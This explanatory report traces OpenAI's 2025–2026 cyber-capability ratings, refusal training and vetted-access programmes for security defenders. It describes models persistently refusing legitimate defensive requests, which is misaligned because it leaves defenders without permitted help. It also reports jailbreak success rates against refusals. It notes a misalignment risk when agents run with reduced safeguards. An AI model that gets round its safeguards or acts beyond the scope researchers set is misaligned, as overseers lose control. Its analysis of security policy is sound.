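| CVE-Bench (OpenAI) | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, 15 scenarios (OpenAI) | 8 passed (53%) | 12 passed (80%) |
| Network attack simulation (Irregular) | 68% | 86% |
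| Vulnerability research and exploitation (Irregular) | 75% | 72% |
| Evasion (Irregular) | 52% | 53% |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | none solved | none solved |

Among OpenAI's own tests, only Cyber Range shows a large difference between the two models. OpenAI had added four scenarios since December, and GPT-5.2-Codex failed all of them. The company had also removed the unintended way to solve Leaked Token, but it still counted GPT-5.2-Codex's earlier pass. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the repaired version, so the gap between the models was probably wider than the table shows.

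The Cyber Range score still shows little about how consistently the model performs. But OpenAI had other reasons to think the model had improved. The model solved a reverse-engineering scenario that earlier models had solved only with extra hints, and in another scenario it kept an operation going over an unreliable connection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model and saw it still producing new findings after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens.

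Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex describes the model as "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Irregular called the High designation conservative. In the same comparison, plain GPT-5.2 scored 100%, 80% and 53%, matching or beating both Codex models in every category. Both GPT-5.2 models ran in Irregular's own agent, while GPT-5.3-Codex ran in Codex with web search, so comparisons with it are less exact. The scores of the two GPT-5.2 models are more directly comparable, and they cast doubt on OpenAI's description of GPT-5.2-Codex as its most cyber-capable model at launch.

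In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out, whereas in December it had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the evidence was insufficient. OpenAI still maintained that strong results on its three tests did not prove High capability, but it now considered them enough to apply the safeguards that High requires.

OpenAI may not have changed its rule. The phrase "potentially High" in the December card suggests that the warning thresholds already existed and that GPT-5.2-Codex fell below one of them. If so, a small difference on CVE-Bench may have mattered a great deal. OpenAI repeated in February that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the necessary consistency.

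The two labels are less informative about the models than they seem, because OpenAI neither found that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate serious attacks nor ruled this out for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex solved no CyScenarioBench challenges, which is strong evidence against High capability, but GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none and OpenAI still treated it as High.

The precautionary approach makes it less likely that OpenAI will release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, but it may also restrict legitimate security work to guard against abilities the model doesn't have. OpenAI accepted that tradeoff again in March, when it treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High on the same grounds, although that model scored below GPT-5.3-Codex on both CVE-Bench and Cyber Range.

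### Biology and AI self-improvement

OpenAI treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High capability in biology and chemistry and applied the same safeguards as for other GPT-5 models. The model had OpenAI's best score on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, on which every model tested beat the median expert's 22.1%. On open-ended questions about published laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement, a firmer conclusion than it had reached on cybersecurity. One of its self-improvement tests consists of 20 research and engineering problems that had each taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. GPT-5.2-Codex still had the top score in March 2026, at 8.33%, or fewer than two of the 20 problems.

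## Access for defensive security users, December 2025 to November 2026

Although OpenAI placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High, it still had to decide which security requests the model should accept. A defender checking a patch can ask for an exploit in the same words as an attacker. OpenAI trained the model to refuse some of these requests and began building a separate access route for people who could show they were defenders.

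### Cyber refusal training

OpenAI wanted the model to help as much as possible with security education but to refuse practical guidance for abuse, such as creating malware, stealing credentials or chaining exploits. It tested how often the model followed this policy, using examples it had kept out of training. According to the system card, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.921 on production data and 0.939 on synthetic data, while GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.966 and 0.993.

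OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as performing slightly below GPT-5.2 Thinking, but the gap looks larger when their failure rates are compared. GPT-5.2-Codex departed from the policy in 7.9% of the production examples, against 3.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and in 6.1% of the synthetic ones, against 0.7%. OpenAI didn't report how many of these failures were harmful answers and how many, if any, were needless refusals.

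OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also become minimally less helpful on harmless security requests and slightly less helpful on high-risk dual-use ones, but gave no figures for either. Defenders such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, routinely make high-risk requests.

Users can also try to get around refusals with jailbreaks, prompts written for that purpose. In a test of known jailbreaks across many kinds of harmful content, GPT-5.2-Codex avoided unsafe answers 93.3% of the time, down from 96.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the failure rate doubled. OpenAI considered this acceptable because it didn't intend the model for general chat. The company also monitored use for signs of abuse, and warned that technical safeguards alone might not be enough as models improved.

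### What the React case shows

OpenAI's main example of the benefit to defenders was that Andrew MacPherson found new flaws in React while studying React2Shell, a critical vulnerability disclosed shortly before.

The React team then published three vulnerabilities. OpenAI clearly connects MacPherson with one of them, CVE-2025-55183, which could expose an application's source code. OpenAI's announcement says he found "vulnerabilities", in the plural, but doesn't name any others.

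MacPherson's case isn't direct evidence about GPT-5.2-Codex, because he used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other agents. It also gives little support to the idea that defenders needed special access, since he finished the work before OpenAI announced its pilot, and OpenAI doesn't mention loosening any restrictions.

### The December pilot

OpenAI argued that security teams ran into restrictions when they imitated attackers, analysed malware or stress-tested critical infrastructure. Its invitation-only pilot was meant to remove those restrictions for security professionals with a record of responsible disclosure (reporting flaws privately so that the maker can fix them) and for organisations with a clear professional use for the models. Anyone doing ethical security work could express interest.

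The pilot offered more permissive models and access to upcoming capabilities. OpenAI didn't name the models or list which requests would be allowed. GPT-5.2-Codex itself required no invitation.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI turned the pilot into a named programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a system based on identity and trust. Individuals could now verify their identity through an automated check, but the most permissive models still required an invitation.

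The change mattered because OpenAI had added classifiers, separate programs that detect suspicious security activity, which could interrupt legitimate work even when the model itself would have helped. Approved users had fewer interruptions, but OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. It also committed $10 million in API credits, aimed at teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

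In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers of access (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The highest tier included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The model could also reverse-engineer compiled programs, so an analyst could look for malware or flaws without the source code. OpenAI first gave it to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and announced no change to the February prohibitions.

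Individuals applied through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff, according to TestingCatalog. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, a source told Axios (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

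GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses React2Shell to show how the levels of access differed:

- **Default GPT-5.5** refused to write a working exploit, but offered safer help such as a scanner for vulnerable versions.
- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access** wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It declined to run the attack against a live internet address.
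- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** built a tool for attacking the live target and checked that it worked on a local test service.

OpenAI recommended the middle level for most defenders. It said its safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems and techniques for staying hidden in a system. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing.

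OpenAI trained the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable. It released the full version to verified defenders in June. That version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. OpenAI also let security companies build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their own products, so some defenders could benefit through a supplier.

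### Daybreak Blue and Red

In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. This tier gave them general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen security requests. Daybreak Red added models trained specifically for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. Approved individuals and organisations could apply for either tier.

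Removing the outer safeguards didn't remove the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model itself. OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits and bypassing logins:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

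For this kind of work, Blue was barely more useful than an ordinary account. The figures measure how often a model answered requests instead of refusing them, and an answer doesn't necessarily contain a working exploit. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that bypasses password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Cookies can keep a user logged in to websites, so a thief could use the tool to take over accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while the other models refused. In February, OpenAI had given stealing credentials as its example of a clearly malicious request. A company testing its own computers may have a good reason to want the tool, but at this level the safeguards depend much more on who is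 asking and whether they have permission than on the request itself.

OpenAI therefore required users to pass identity checks, provide legal attestations and limit their use to approved purposes, and it monitored their accounts. From 1 September, individuals also had to use hardware security keys.

On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, and aimed for defenders to use it within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to groups with small security budgets, including water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. The money lowered the cost of Daybreak, but OpenAI did not announce looser rules for what the models would do. Thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using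 the programme. Later that month, OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access for defending civilian infrastructure.

### GPT-6 Cyber

By September OpenAI's general-purpose models were so capable that it restricted their strongest security abilities too. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes this level as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers due to follow within days. It kept Astra's most powerful security capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as potentially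 high risk.

GPT-6 Cyber, a security-tuned version of Astra, followed on 5 November. OpenAI rated it Critical as well, less than eleven months after rating GPT-5.2-Codex below High. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, but that OpenAI planned to include all Red customers within weeks. The model supports advanced vulnerability research and exploit development, but OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

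### Friction and exclusion

The programme reduced obstacles for defenders more slowly than its announcements might suggest. Leading AI models still refused requests from many defenders in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.5-Cyber, previously its most permissive model, had persistently refused security researchers' requests. That model failed to complete more than 40% of OpenAI's own set of advanced requests.

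Approval could also conflict with confidentiality. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit access to permissive models for customers who didn't let it keep their data, or who used the models through another company's platform. OpenAI needs some record of what users do to detect misuse, but a security team examining secret code or an unpatched flaw has good reason not to leave copies with a supplier.

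The December criteria favoured people with a professional record over students and hobbyists, who may have the skill to find a serious flaw but have never disclosed one. Automated identity checks made entry easier from February, and OpenAI argued that objective criteria were better than having the company decide by hand who gets to defend themselves. But those checks gave only the lower level of access, and users still needed further vetting for the permissive models.

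O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that large companies can pay for vetted access to check their systems, but those systems depend on open-source projects whose maintainers have no comparable budget. When other people use AI to find flaws in these projects, the maintainers have to deal with the results. O'Shei still regards restricted access as a practical response because it gives defenders a head start.

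OpenAI's programmes partly answer this objection. By April it had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects, and in September it made maintainers one of the priority groups for its $1 billion commitment. Companies and approved individuals could both apply to Daybreak. But OpenAI chose which customers got GPT-6 Cyber first, and maintainers outside that group had to wait while others used a stronger model on the same code.

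Anthropic took a narrower approach in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model also aimed at defensive security work. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* contrasted OpenAI's plan to admit many verified defenders with Mythos, which was limited to a small group of major companies. A smaller group is easier to supervise, but it leaves out more of the people who maintain important software. The contrast was weaker by November, because OpenAI also first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group. Shao describes Anthropic's Glasswing programme as giving vetted users capabilities that its public models might block, a purpose similar to Daybreak's.

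### Does identity prove intent?

An identity check shows who opened an account, but not what that person plans to do. A qualified tester can attack a system without permission, and a criminal can steal a qualified tester's account. In OpenAI's React2Shell example, the prompt names a live target without showing that the user has permission to test it.

OpenAI acknowledged in May that to widen access, it needed to be more confident about which systems users were targeting and whether the work was authorised. It treats identity as one signal among several and combines it with monitoring and limits on approved use. It also requires stronger account security to guard against account theft. The legal attestations are a weaker check because a dishonest user can sign one, but they make it harder to claim afterwards that an attack was an honest mistake.

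I think the best argument for checking identity is that the alternatives are worse, because no amount of training on the text of requests will let a model distinguish a defender from an attacker who sends the same request. A verified user also has more to lose, since OpenAI can connect misuse to a real person and close the account. This should deter a consultant with a reputation to protect, but it would do much less against an attacker who has taken over a legitimate company's systems.

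Even a trustworthy user may lose control of an agent. OpenAI wrote in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and advised customers to run security work in isolated environments without access to sensitive systems or the open internet. It also encouraged Codex users to switch from full access to a mode that reviews risky actions before they run. Identity checks can't guard against misalignment, so it matters whether GPT-6 Cyber stays within the limits that researchers set.

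### Evidence of benefit and misuse

OpenAI has published much evidence that its models find serious flaws. It used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed the high-severity flaw OpenAI reported. With GPT-6 Cyber, researchers found 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox and wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) cites a report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in a Firefox security advisory.

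There is less evidence that the access programme itself helped. OpenAI's own researchers found the V8 flaws, and they would have had the model even without the programme. In April OpenAI reported that Codex Security, its tool for scanning and repairing code, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. That is a large practical benefit, but the figure doesn't show how much of the work depended on trusted access.

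More direct support comes from SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He also said that fewer unnecessary refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. Atkinson was speaking as a customer in OpenAI's own announcement, and he didn't separate the effect of a better model from that of looser restrictions. OpenAI also reported that staff at US water systems had used the company's support to develop patches and confirm fixes while the systems kept running, but it didn't say how many flaws they fixed.

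Even less information is available about misuse. OpenAI's main posts on the programme from February to September give no figures for rejected applications, suspended accounts or abuse by approved users. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether the vetting keeps attackers out and how many honest researchers it turns away.
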